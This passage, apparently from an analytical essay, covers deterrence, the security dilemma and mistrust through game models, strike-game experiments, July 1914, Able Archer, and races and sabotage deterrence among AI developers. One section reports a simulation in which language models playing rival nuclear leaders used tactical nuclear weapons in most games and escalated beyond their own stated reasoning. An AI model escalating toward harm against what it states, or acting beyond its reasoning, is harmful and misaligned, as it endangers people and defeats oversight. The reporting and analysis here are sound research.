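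Zagare instead lets preferences vary. A threat is *credible* if the state making it would rather fight than give way, and *capable* if the other side would rather keep the status quo than suffer the conflict. As in sequential equilibrium, each side must choose rationally at every point in the game.

In one of his games, a challenger decides whether to make a demand. If it does, the defender can concede or resist. If the defender resists, the challenger can back down or fight. Suppose both sides would rather give way than fight. The challenger would back down if it met resistance, so the defender can safely resist. The challenger therefore makes no demand, and deterrence works even though the defender's threat is not credible.

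Now suppose that only the challenger would rather fight than back down. The defender would concede to a demand, so the challenger makes one and deterrence fails. In a third case, the defender would fight, but the challenger prefers even war to the status quo. The defender's threat is then credible but not capable, and deterrence fails again. Zagare concludes that a capable threat is necessary but not sufficient for deterrence, and that a credible threat is neither necessary nor sufficient.

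The effect of overrating resolve therefore depends on whose resolve is overrated. A defender that wrongly thinks the challenger would fight will concede when it could have resisted, which weakens deterrence, whereas a challenger that makes the same mistake about the defender will make no demand. Misjudging capability can also lead to war. Zagare reports that the political scientist Kenneth Waltz blamed the breakdown of 1914 on leaders who thought they could wage war with small losses. If Waltz was right, they might have gone to war even if they had understood each other's resolve perfectly.

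### Mutual deterrence between states of uncertain resolve

In mutual deterrence each side is both challenger and defender. In *Perfect Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) analyse a game of this kind in which neither side is sure whether the other would fight. They find equilibria in which deterrence can succeed, but also "attack" equilibria and a "bluff" equilibrium.

A simple, made-up version shows how all three can arise. Two states decide at the same moment whether to attack. If only one attacks, the other can either retaliate, which means war, or give way. If both attack, there is war. A state gets 1.5 from winning and 1 from peace. A "hard" state gets 0 from war and −1 from giving way, so it retaliates. A "soft" state gets −1 from war and 0 from giving way, so it gives way. Each state knows only its own type and the share of states that are hard.

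If 40% of states are hard, mutual deterrence is an equilibrium. A hard state that attacked a restrained rival would win 60% of the time and expect a payoff of 0.9, less than the 1 it gets from peace. A soft state would expect only 0.5 from attacking.

If only 10% of states are hard, mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either type would gain by attacking. In an attack equilibrium, one state always attacks and the other never strikes first. The victim gives way nine times in ten and retaliates otherwise. In the bluff equilibrium, all hard states attack, and so do about 26% of soft ones, which hope to meet another soft state that has held back. Each side attacks one time in three. Peace lasts in 44% of encounters, one side gives way in another 44%, and war breaks out in 11%.

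An exaggerated view of each other's resolve can preserve the peace. If both sides believed that 40% of states were hard, meaning they would resist an attack, when the true figure was 10%, every state could hold back and nobody would test the belief. If they believed 10% when the true figure was 40%, some state would attack and meet resistance far more often than it expected.

Even at 40%, there is a second equilibrium in which hard states attack and soft ones do not. A hard state that expects other hard states to attack loses nothing by attacking them, since war will happen anyway, and it gains if its rival is soft. Only 36% of encounters are then peaceful. A reputation for resolve protects the peace only if others expect a hard state to retaliate but not to attack unprovoked.

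### The fear of a first strike

In this illustration, a side's losses from war do not depend on who starts it. Schelling's essay *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1960), which contains the story of the householder and the burglar, concerns situations where a side loses more if the other strikes first, so each may strike first for fear that the other will.

How easily this happens depends on l, the loss from suffering a first strike. Suppose two nuclear powers keep their missiles in a few exposed silos, so that l is 10. With g = 0.5, each side can tolerate only a 5% chance that the other will strike. If the missiles were on submarines instead, a surprise attack could no longer destroy most of them, so l might fall to 1 and the tolerable chance would rise to 33%.

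The difference is even larger for fear alone. Suppose 3% of rivals are bad and certain to strike. A state with exposed missiles should then strike first if it expects more than about 2% of normal rivals to strike out of fear, while a state with survivable forces can hold back unless it expects more than 31% of them to do so.

Survivable forces also make false alarms less dangerous. In the earlier case of a 1% prior suspicion and a 5% error rate, a state with survivable forces would ignore an alarm, but one with exposed missiles would launch them. A state with exposed missiles would do better to wait only if its warning system gave a false alarm at least 20% of the time.

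Forces that can survive a first strike reduce the temptation to attack as well as the fear of being attacked. If the victim can still retaliate, the attacker gains less by striking first, so g falls too. With l = 1 and g = 0, each side could tolerate a 50% chance of attack.

### When more weapons make peace less stable

Larger arsenals should strengthen deterrence by making war worse for everyone, but they may also make it more important to strike first. According to a summary by Baliga and colleagues, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010) show that in a coordination game, new weapons can increase the incentive to pre-empt faster than they strengthen deterrence.

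The condition for risk dominance, g + l < 1, helps to explain how. In the original payoffs, before peace was rescaled to 1 and conflict to 0, it requires the gap between striking first and being struck first to be smaller than the gap between peace and mutual war. Weapons make peace more robust if they widen the second gap faster than the first.

The figures below are made up to show what can happen as both sides arm. Peace is worth 10 throughout.

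| Both sides' weapons | Striking first | Mutual war | Suffering a first strike | g | l | Tolerable suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 12 | 2 | −2 | 1.25 | 0.5 | None |
| Moderate (running example) | 6 | 2 | −6 | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| Many, but exposed | 6 | −6 | −30 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Many, and survivable | −20 | −30 | −40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% |

When states have few weapons, each does better by attacking a peaceful rival than by keeping the peace, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Moderate arsenals remove that temptation and make peace possible. Larger but vulnerable arsenals make mutual war much worse, but peace can withstand less suspicion because a surprise attack now has such a large effect on the outcome. Peace is risk dominant only in the last row, so only there could it survive the small errors in each side's private information that global games introduce.

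If two governments knew each other's payoffs and had no doubts about each other's motives, peace would be an equilibrium in each of the last three rows. They might then see no danger in moving from moderate arsenals to large exposed ones. The danger appears once they allow for doubt about what the other side will do.

### Errors that strengthen deterrence

In the deterrence game, an attacker's choice depends on how much retaliation it expects. At an error rate of 5%, the defender retaliates after 36% of alarms, which leaves the attacker just willing to hold back. If the attacker wrongly believed the figure was 60%, it would never attack, because it would expect a payoff of 0.6 from attacking and 0.94 from restraint. If it believed the figure was only 20%, it would always attack, because it would expect 1.2 from attacking and 0.98 from restraint. An attacker that overrates the defender's resolve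 or ability to detect attacks is therefore easier to deter.

A defender's own exaggerated fears can have the same effect. Suppose it believes that its rival attacks 10% of the time. An alarm then raises its suspicion to 69%, so it retaliates after every alarm. A rival that understood this would never attack, since it would get 0 from attacking and 0.9 from restraint. The defender's payoff would be 0.975, higher than the 0.951 it gets with accurate beliefs, because its excessive suspicion acts like a binding commitment to retaliate, which it could not otherwise make. The rival is worse off, since it suffers retaliation for every false alarm. In the security dilemma, the same exaggerated suspicion gives no protection against a normal rival and can start a needless war.

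The advantage also depends on the rival accepting undeserved retaliation without hitting back. The game ends after the defender's move, so it does not model how the rival would respond.

A rival that overestimates a government's willingness to retaliate is less likely to attack for gain. But a government that looks ready for war may also look ready to start one, and it can seldom choose which of these impressions others exaggerate. If exposed forces mean that each side can tolerate only a 5% chance of attack, a tough reputation that raised the rival's estimate of that chance from 3% to 6% would give it a reason to strike first. If both sides had forces that can survive an attack and the limit were 33%, the same reputation would probably deter the rival more than frighten it.

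## Evidence from experiments and from history

When one state attacks another, outsiders can rarely tell whether it acted from greed or fear. Experimenters can separate the two by designing a game in which nobody profits from attacking. Anyone who still attacks must be acting from fear, spite or confusion.

### Who strikes when nobody can gain

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) paired participants who knew nothing about each other and gave each of them 1,500 yen. Each player had a button that cost 100 yen to press, took 1,000 yen from the other player and disabled the other's button. If neither pressed within the time limit, both kept their 1,500 yen, the most anyone could earn. About half pressed. When only one player had a working button and so had nothing to fear, just one in 26 used it, so spite explains very little of the aggression.

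These payoffs fit the simultaneous security dilemma. If both players press, each has an even chance of being first and can expect 950 yen. That makes g and l about 0.82 each, so restraint pays only if the chance of meeting an attacker is at most 18%. Simunovic writes in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on this research, that participants had no reason to expect that the other player wanted to strike. But half of them did strike, so their fear was accurate, though their own strikes had created the danger. At that rate of attack, a player could expect 1,175 yen from pressing and only 1,000 from holding back.

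*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) repeated the game with 176 Japanese students, who had less to lose. Each student started with 1,000 yen, and a strike took 500 from its victim.

| Study | g and l | Highest chance of attack at which restraint pays | Share that attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, first experiment | 0.82 | 18% | 50% |
| 2013, second experiment | 0.82 | 18% | 30% |
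| 2017 | 0.67 | 33% | 19% |

In the 2017 study, fewer people attacked than the limit allowed, so restraint was the better choice. The model predicts that people will attack less often when a surprise attack does less harm to its victim. The results are consistent with this, although other differences between the studies may have contributed.

The students also rated how satisfied they would be with each outcome. Only five of the 176 preferred a successful attack to mutual restraint, so about 3% had the preferences of a bad type. Of the 34 who attacked, 17 said they would have been happier if both had held back, and another 12 were indifferent. Attackers reported more concern than the other students that their partner would press first, though they answered after the game and may have been justifying what they had done.

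Men attacked far more often than women in 2017 (30% against 5%), a gap not seen in the earlier experiments. The researchers suggest overconfidence as one explanation. A player who is sure of being faster expects to get 900 yen from striking, whatever the other does, and so should strike if the chance that the other will attack is above 20%, rather than 33%.

The researchers also divided the students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Students attacked members of either group at the same rate, 19.3%. A group label alone did not create mistrust, though we can infer little from this about groups that have fought each other.

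### Shields and arsenals

In these games, players can protect themselves only by attacking. Kashihara and Shimizu (2024) added a shield, which blocked an attack and harmed nobody. They also removed the time pressure and let both attacks take effect if both players attacked, so attacking no longer gave any protection. Each of their 1,153 Japanese participants started with 500 points. Players gave up 100 points to attack or to use a shield, and lost 400 if they were hit by an unblocked attack.

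Against a Japanese opponent, 14% of players attacked, 42% bought the shield and 45% did neither. At that rate of attack, an unprotected player would lose about 54 points on average, so the shield cost nearly twice the expected damage. Some buyers may have been guarding against a large loss rather than overestimating the danger. Against an immigrant opponent, 48% bought the shield, but the difference was not significant by the standard Kashihara and Shimizu had set in advance.

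The 14% who attacked had no defensive reason to. That is more than the one in 26 in the earlier test of spite, but all 500 points were worth only 100 yen, so acting on malice cost little. The more useful result is that most frightened people chose the shield when they had one, an option Jervis thought states rarely have.

Fear has more time to affect players' choices when a game lasts several rounds. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), two players accumulated earnings, and each could "deactivate" the other in any round. The victim lost everything earned so far and most future income, and could no longer strike back. The study found that players did not strike out of pure nastiness but strongly feared that the other player would. Mutual trust considerably reduced hostility. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that fear led as many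 as 80% of participants to strike.

That later study added weapons to the game. In each of 12 rounds, 228 Australian students could spend one Australian dollar on a "rocket". For another 1.50 dollars, the player with more rockets could strike and deactivate the other. A strike between players with equal numbers of rockets deactivated both, and a player with fewer rockets who struck deactivated only itself. If both players cared only about money and knew this about each other, they would buy no rockets and never strike.

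| Version | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spending on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start, arsenals visible | 13 of 29 (45%) | 7.22 dollars |
| Equal start, arsenals hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | 7.60 dollars |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | 2.43 dollars |
| Half a rocket ahead, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | 3.27 dollars |

Hiding the arsenals prevented most strikes but did not stop the arms race. With visible arsenals, one player got ahead in 17 pairs, and that player struck immediately in nine of them. With hidden arsenals, one player got ahead in 16 pairs, but nobody in those pairs struck, because neither player could be sure of being stronger. Three strikes occurred in the other pairs with hidden arsenals. All three destroyed both players, and one was an accident. Openness about weapons can therefore show a player when an attack would succeed,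 which is the problem Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control. The result depends on players still being able to retaliate with hidden weapons.

In the trade version, the players could also divide seven dollars each round, and they usually split it equally. This made peace worth more, which lowers both g and l in the security dilemma. Strikes became less common.

### How people see their own side

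National rivalry can raise fear. Gries's *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict* describes a pre-emptive strike game with 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students. Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots. According to Kashihara and Shimizu, many attackers switched to a defensive option when the researchers then offered them one. In a second experiment, 127 American adults watched real television interviews about economic ties with China. Those who saw a more positive portrayal struck Chinese opponents less often but treated Japanese opponents no differently.

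Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments with members of the public in China and the United States. In both countries they found evidence of the failure of empathy that Jervis saw in Acheson, where people do not notice how their own side's moves look to the other. Asking people to consider the other side's perspective did not reliably help, because it could make them more hostile or more conciliatory, depending on what they already believed.

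Even successful empathy might backfire in a security dilemma. Suppose that a government in the running example realises how frightening its own conduct looks. It may conclude that its rival is peaceful but likely to arm out of fear. If it expects more than about 26% of normal rivals to do so, its best response is to arm as well. Empathy with a frightened rival helps only if the government can then make the rival less afraid. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on perception between the United States and China, also warns of risks in relying on perspective-taking as a cure.

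Governments also make these judgements in groups. In a large experiment by Kertzer and co-authors, groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less in response to new information. If groups are equally slow to revise their views of a rival's motives, reassurance will take longer than Bayes' rule implies.

### Mistrust outside the laboratory

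After the wars of the 1990s, some Croatian villages could pick up Serbian radio, which was intended for Serbs and carried some nationalist content. Dellavigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism*, found more votes for extreme nationalist parties and more ethnically offensive graffiti in villages with reception. They also played Serbian radio to Croatian students in a laboratory and found that it increased anti-Serb feeling.

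Acemoglu and Wolitzky take the study as evidence that distrust is a key driver of conflict spirals. It shows that hostile messages meant for one's own side can alarm people across a border, even without any action against them. But votes and graffiti measure hostility, which may come from anger as well as from a higher estimate of the danger. The study also does not establish that the listeners were wrong about Serbian nationalism.

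Research on Africa covers much longer periods. Besley and Reynal-Querol, whose work Acemoglu and Wolitzky summarise, found that places exposed to conflict between 1400 and 1700 had more conflict after independence, lower trust and stronger ethnic identities. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou found that ethnic groups split by colonial borders experienced more political violence in the early 21st century. Mistrust could link the past to the present in both cases, but so could weak government or disputes over land. Like the studies of Uganda and the slave trade, this work does not measure how much one group mistrusts a particular rival.

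### July 1914

Historians have more direct evidence of what leaders thought of particular rivals. On 23 July 1914, about four weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum that it expected Serbia to reject. Germany had already promised support. Leaders in Vienna saw Serbia as a danger to their empire's survival. Many in Berlin hoped Russia would stay out, but thought that if war had to come, it should come before Russia finished strengthening its army.

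Ministers in St Petersburg saw a German-backed attempt to crush Serbia, and feared that backing down would invite further demands. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Its foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, maintained that a mobilised army could stand at the border without attacking. Germany's war plan did not allow for such a pause, because it required defeating France quickly, before Russia was ready. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. On Sazonov's account, Russia had chosen a guarded reply, and Germany treated it as H.

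Historians disagree about whether leaders misread one another in any important way before the First World War. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that many scholars believe no European leader wanted a major war. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) is a well-known example. Grey, the British foreign secretary, later wrote that each side had interpreted the other's arms purchases as hostile. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders knowingly risked a great war in pursuit of world power. If he was right, Russia's fear of Germany was justified and better information would not have removed it. Marc Trachtenberg argues that Russian leaders understood that general mobilisation would very probably mean war, in which case Germany's response would not have surprised them.

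Germany's wish to fight before Russia grew stronger is also hard to fit into the basic game. A German government could have understood Russia's present intentions perfectly and still attacked because it feared Russia's future power. We therefore cannot infer from the outbreak of war how much mistrust, misperception and a change in the balance of power each contributed to it.

A clearer case of misperception came after the fighting began. German soldiers killed thousands of Belgian and French civilians, often because they wrongly believed that civilians had shot at them. Reports of the killings hardened Germany's enemies. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, the Germans did not properly understand how the killings had escalated the war.

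### Able Archer, 1983

In November 1983, NATO ran Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. NATO regarded it as routine, but the Soviet leadership had spent two years looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack through an intelligence effort called Operation RYaN. American Pershing II missiles were also about to arrive in West Germany, from which they could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

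In September, a Soviet warning system had reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm and did not pass it on. He later called the decision "a guess", as Abbink and colleagues recount. He also explained that a real first strike would hardly have used so few missiles. A well-designed alarm system can use such details to separate faults from attacks, but the signal in the sequential game can only be D or H. Unlike Able Archer, which was a real event that Moscow had to interpret, Petrov's alarm came from a fault in the system and involved no American action.

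American intelligence later reported that Soviet forces had put nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert during NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise. Leonard Perroots, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level. His advice kept the Soviets from seeing another signal that could have confirmed their fears. Perroots did not know how alarmed Moscow might be, so he was right partly by luck.

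American officials disagreed about how serious the danger had been. An intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Historians are still divided. Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the Soviet military followed the exercise and recognised it as an exercise. Others give more weight to the alert and to the testimony of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain. Access to Soviet records remains limited, so nobody can settle what the leadership believed.

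RYaN also shows how mistrust can affect the signals themselves. Gordievsky said that KGB officers abroad sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. In the models, π is a fixed property of the signal and does not depend on μ. But if a suspicious government rewards its officials for finding threats, false alarms will become more common as mistrust grows. They will also cluster, and a government that treats several such reports as independent evidence will become far too confident.

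The reports that reached Washington helped correct a misunderstanding. On 18 November, Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that his government ought to tell them nobody intended one.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can run a simulated crisis many times, unlike the events of 1983. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games. Accidental escalation, in which an action went further than the model's stated reasoning had called for, occurred in 86% of the games.

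Simulations like this let researchers choose the rate of accidents, repeat the same crisis and record the reasons each player gives. Researchers could therefore test whether accidents do less harm when both sides can see them, as the repeated security dilemma predicts. Governments could also use the simulations to see in advance what advice they might get from such a model in a crisis.

Simulations with language models are much weaker evidence about how states behave. A language model has no population to lose and no generals or voters to answer to, and its choices may reflect the wording of the scenario or the stories about nuclear war in its training data. A game that starts in a nuclear crisis cannot show how often crises arise. The number of accidents depends on the rules of the simulation, so it is not an estimate of how often real governments misread each other.

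### What researchers have measured

In the laboratory, researchers set the payoffs, so they know the first-strike advantage and second-strike disadvantage exactly. For states, they have to infer both from weapons, geography, tactics and how much each government values peace. Researchers can partly measure mistrust. Results from the strike games suggest that only a few per cent of participants prefer a successful attack to peace, but the participants were playing for small sums. They also rated their fear on a scale rather than stating a probability. Experimenters could pay them for accurate guesses about how many others will strike, and compare those guesses with the cutoff.

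The false-alarm rate, π, is the least well known. Estimating it requires counting both peaceful moves and those that were misread. Known misreadings are an unreliable sample because dangerous ones attract attention and a rival may not disclose others.

Even a complete record would leave much uncertainty. Suppose historians examined 20 comparable military exercises and found that the other side had mistaken one for preparations to attack. The best estimate of π would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 25%. In the running example, that range includes error rates so low that false alarms hardly matter and rates so high that the second mover should ignore alarms. If historians decided that the one misreading had never happened, as sceptics argue about Able Archer, the estimate would fall to zero, but rates up to about 17% would still be plausible.

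Surveys might provide larger samples. Researchers could ask officials on one side whether they consider certain moves hostile, choosing moves that the other side's government considers routine. They could also ask that government's officials to predict the answers, to measure how well they understand the way their moves are seen. But respondents would have time to think and would not be facing a possible missile attack.

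## AI developers and states that cannot verify each other

A company or government that builds advanced AI may be willing to go slowly if its rivals do the same, but it usually can't see how careful they are. This looks like the security dilemma. Restraint (D) would mean giving safety work the time it needs, and the hawkish action (H) would mean racing ahead or cutting that work. The first-strike advantage, g, would come from racing against a careful rival, and the second-strike disadvantage, l, from staying careful while a rival races. Mistrust would be the chance that a rival races whatever happens, and π the chance that the rival mistakes caution for a cover for racing.

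### Whether an AI race is a security dilemma

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) gives payoffs that can test this translation. The team that builds the first successful AI gets 1, and every other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, every team gets 0. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

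Suppose two equally capable developers with an enmity of 0.5 must each decide whether to take a dangerous shortcut. If only one takes it, that developer is certain to finish first. Otherwise each has an even chance. In the first two rows below, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. In the last row, both developers release their systems, and each system built with the shortcut carries its own 40% risk of disaster.

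| Risk from a shortcut | Both careful | Racing against a careful rival | Careful against a racing rival | Both racing | g | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 3 | 3 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40% from each system | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.69 | −0.06 |

With a 10% risk, g is above 1 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both developers take the shortcut, and knowing more about each other's intentions would not change that. The game becomes a security dilemma when the risk passes 25%, or half the enmity. With a 40% risk, it can withstand a suspicion of up to 50%. In the last row, l is negative because a developer that joins a racing rival adds a second source of disaster, so it does best to be careful whatever the rival does.

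A small risk can therefore be harder to avoid than a large one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar result from a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. A low risk sustains perpetual racing, while a high risk rules it out.

High enmity makes developers willing to accept large risks. At an enmity of 1, a developer in the example would accept up to a 50% risk of disaster to be sure of finishing first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable. It adds that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

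Such disagreement affects which game the developers think they are playing. If the technology's true risk is 40% but both believe it is 10%, both race and get 0.45 instead of 0.75, even though they have judged each other correctly.

Competition can also make that mistake more likely. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of safety testing, describes how rivalry pushes laboratories to keep tests short. If they test a system at only a few points in its development, their estimate of its danger can suddenly fall far below the true level. Unlike a player in the earlier games, who knew when it had chosen D, an AI developer can sincerely report that it has been careful and be wrong.

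Restraint is also harder to sustain with more rivals. In the running example, each rival has a 10% chance of being a bad type, and a player can tolerate a 1/3 chance of meeting H. If the rivals' types are independent and a single racer is enough to spoil restraint, a developer with three rivals faces a 27% chance that at least one will race, and a developer with four faces a 34% chance. Restraint therefore fails with four rivals, even though every normal developer would prefer it and none has become more suspicious of any particular rival.

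### Why knowing a rival's capability can raise the risk

In the full model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit, C. Each team then picks a level of safety, s, anywhere from 0 to 1, rather than choosing between two actions. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s. When C is large, skill affects who wins much more than cutting corners does.

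Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Each of n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by C. Each extra win is worth s × e, the difference between its own success and another team's. The cost is that the team's AI is more likely to fail in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two balance when

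s = C / (en)

or at full safety if this is above 1. With two teams, C = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x / (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.

If everyone's capability is public, the capability gap between the top two teams decides the outcome. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3, enmity (e) is 1 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below 0.2, which gives it a payoff of almost 0.2 instead of 0. To remove that temptation, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by e, so the winner takes almost no precautions when the top two teams are almost equal.

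The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following risks of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (C) | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every case, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Public information is often the most dangerous, because the leading team takes risks whenever a rival is close behind. When teams know only their own capability, the winner can be reckless only if all the teams are weak, which quickly becomes rare as C grows. Public information is safer than teams knowing only their own capability when enmity is lower and the range of capability is narrow, as in the fourth row.

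Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and C = 2, the three risks rise to 60%, 67% and 67%. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and C is large, because the winner among more teams is less likely to be weak.

In this model, the danger comes from the contest itself, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and not from mistrust. All teams know how much enmity there is, and none of them always races.

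### When disclosure helps

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this for races between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

exp(m k₁) / (exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 95%.

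Disclosure may now show states that they are far apart, in which case both gain little from cutting corners, or that they are close, in which case they race harder. Solving the model for m = 6 and an enmity of 0.9 gives a 63% risk of disaster when the states know that they are level, 46% when they know that one is ahead by 0.5, and 10% when they know that it is ahead by 1. If m falls to 2, even level states take full precautions, because cutting corners no longer improves their chances enough to justify the risk.

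Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In their main illustration (C = 1.44 and e = 0.9), public information becomes riskier when m passes 6. Those values of C and e hardly show how harmful public information can be, because even in the extreme case where any lead is certain to win, the formulas give a risk of about 49.5% with or without it. With a wider range of capability, as in the third row of the table above, public information is much riskier.

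They illustrate the two effects with missiles and satellites. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had four. If the true gap had been public, Washington would have had less reason to hurry. In the satellite race, accurate information had the opposite effect. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite project that he had allowed to proceed slowly.

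These cases fit the theory, but they show more clearly that states sped up than that they neglected safety. In the missile gap, one side also deliberately created a false belief, which the model does not allow.

A wide gap between the leader and the laggard can make a race more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a dangerous technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that when enmity is high, a larger gap instead raises the risk. A state that expects to lose, and hates losing, has little to protect. Laboratory evidence points the same way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which used a race of at least five rounds, identifies falling behind as the main cause of unsafe choices, rather than the size of the risk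 or the players' taste for it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the losing state's precautions affect the overall risk. This makes both states less careful, because part of each one's safety effort now helps only when its rival wins. Safety falls by up to 45% when neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9, and both states' precautions count equally. The last row of the first table gave the opposite result because a second careless system adds to the danger there. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, overall safety is an average, so two careless systems are no more dangerous than one.

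### Capability, safety effort and motive

In the earlier models, better information often helped normal parties keep the peace, although middling signals could do harm. In these race models, better information can cause a disaster. The results are compatible because the two sets of models deal with information about different things.

A developer that knows a rival's capability can judge how much it would gain by cutting corners. This knowledge can lower or raise the risk, for the reasons Emery-Xu and colleagues give. A rival's capability can also be evidence of what the rival has done. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other has kept to it. Armstrong and colleagues assume that capability is fixed before the race begins, so in their analysis it is not evidence of what a rival has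 done.

A developer that knows its rival's *safety effort* can make its own restraint conditional on it. In a single race, both developers would take the 10% shortcut from the first table. But suppose they race again with each generation of models, value each round at 90% of the one before, and stop being careful for good once an inspector catches either of them cheating. If a disaster spoils only one round and inspectors make no false accusations, both stay careful as long as inspectors catch at least 22% of shortcuts in each round. Inspection can't sustain restraint this way if the first winner takes everything, because there is no later round in which to punish cheating.

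A rival's *motive* matters through enmity, which measures how bad a developer considers the rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as a fixed number, but it depends partly on what the developer thinks the rival would do after winning. Misperceived intentions can therefore drive a race even though the model contains no bad types. With two teams, public capabilities and C = 1, the risk of disaster is 67% at an enmity of 1, 42% at 0.5 and 10% at 0.1. If each team wrongly believes that the other would abuse its success, correcting that belief would reduce the risk more than most of the other changes in the tables.

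In these models, the safest policy is therefore to be open about safety work and intentions but more selective about disclosing how close the race is. This is difficult in practice because a convincing report on a system's safety usually has to include what the system can do.

### Deterring AI projects by sabotage

Governments might also use threats to try to stop a dangerous race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) rather than risk being dominated. The sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction" and compare it to nuclear deterrence.

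This case belongs with the deterrence games because the state making the bid prefers victory to mutual restraint. It differs from nuclear deterrence mainly in timing. A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, so the defender must anticipate that success.

How reliably it must do so depends on the prize. Let restraint be worth 1 to the state considering a secret bid, a sabotaged bid 0 and a successful one x. If the defender detects and stops a bid with probability d, the bid is unattractive only when

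d ≥ 1 − 1/x

The defender must stop a third of bids if the prize is worth 1.5, 90% if it is worth 10, and 99% if it is worth 100. The threat is therefore hardest to sustain in the case the proposal is meant for, where the first state to build superintelligence would gain an overwhelming advantage.

Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that AI progress is much harder to monitor than missiles. Chips and data centres are visible, but a better algorithm could let a project advance with fewer of both. A state could miss such a project, or mistake an ordinary one for a bid for dominance.

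Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a serious bid would need large computing facilities and many skilled staff, which give spies and hackers many targets, and that deterrence does not require a perfectly precise red line. The original paper also recommends that states spell out how they would escalate and build data centres away from cities.

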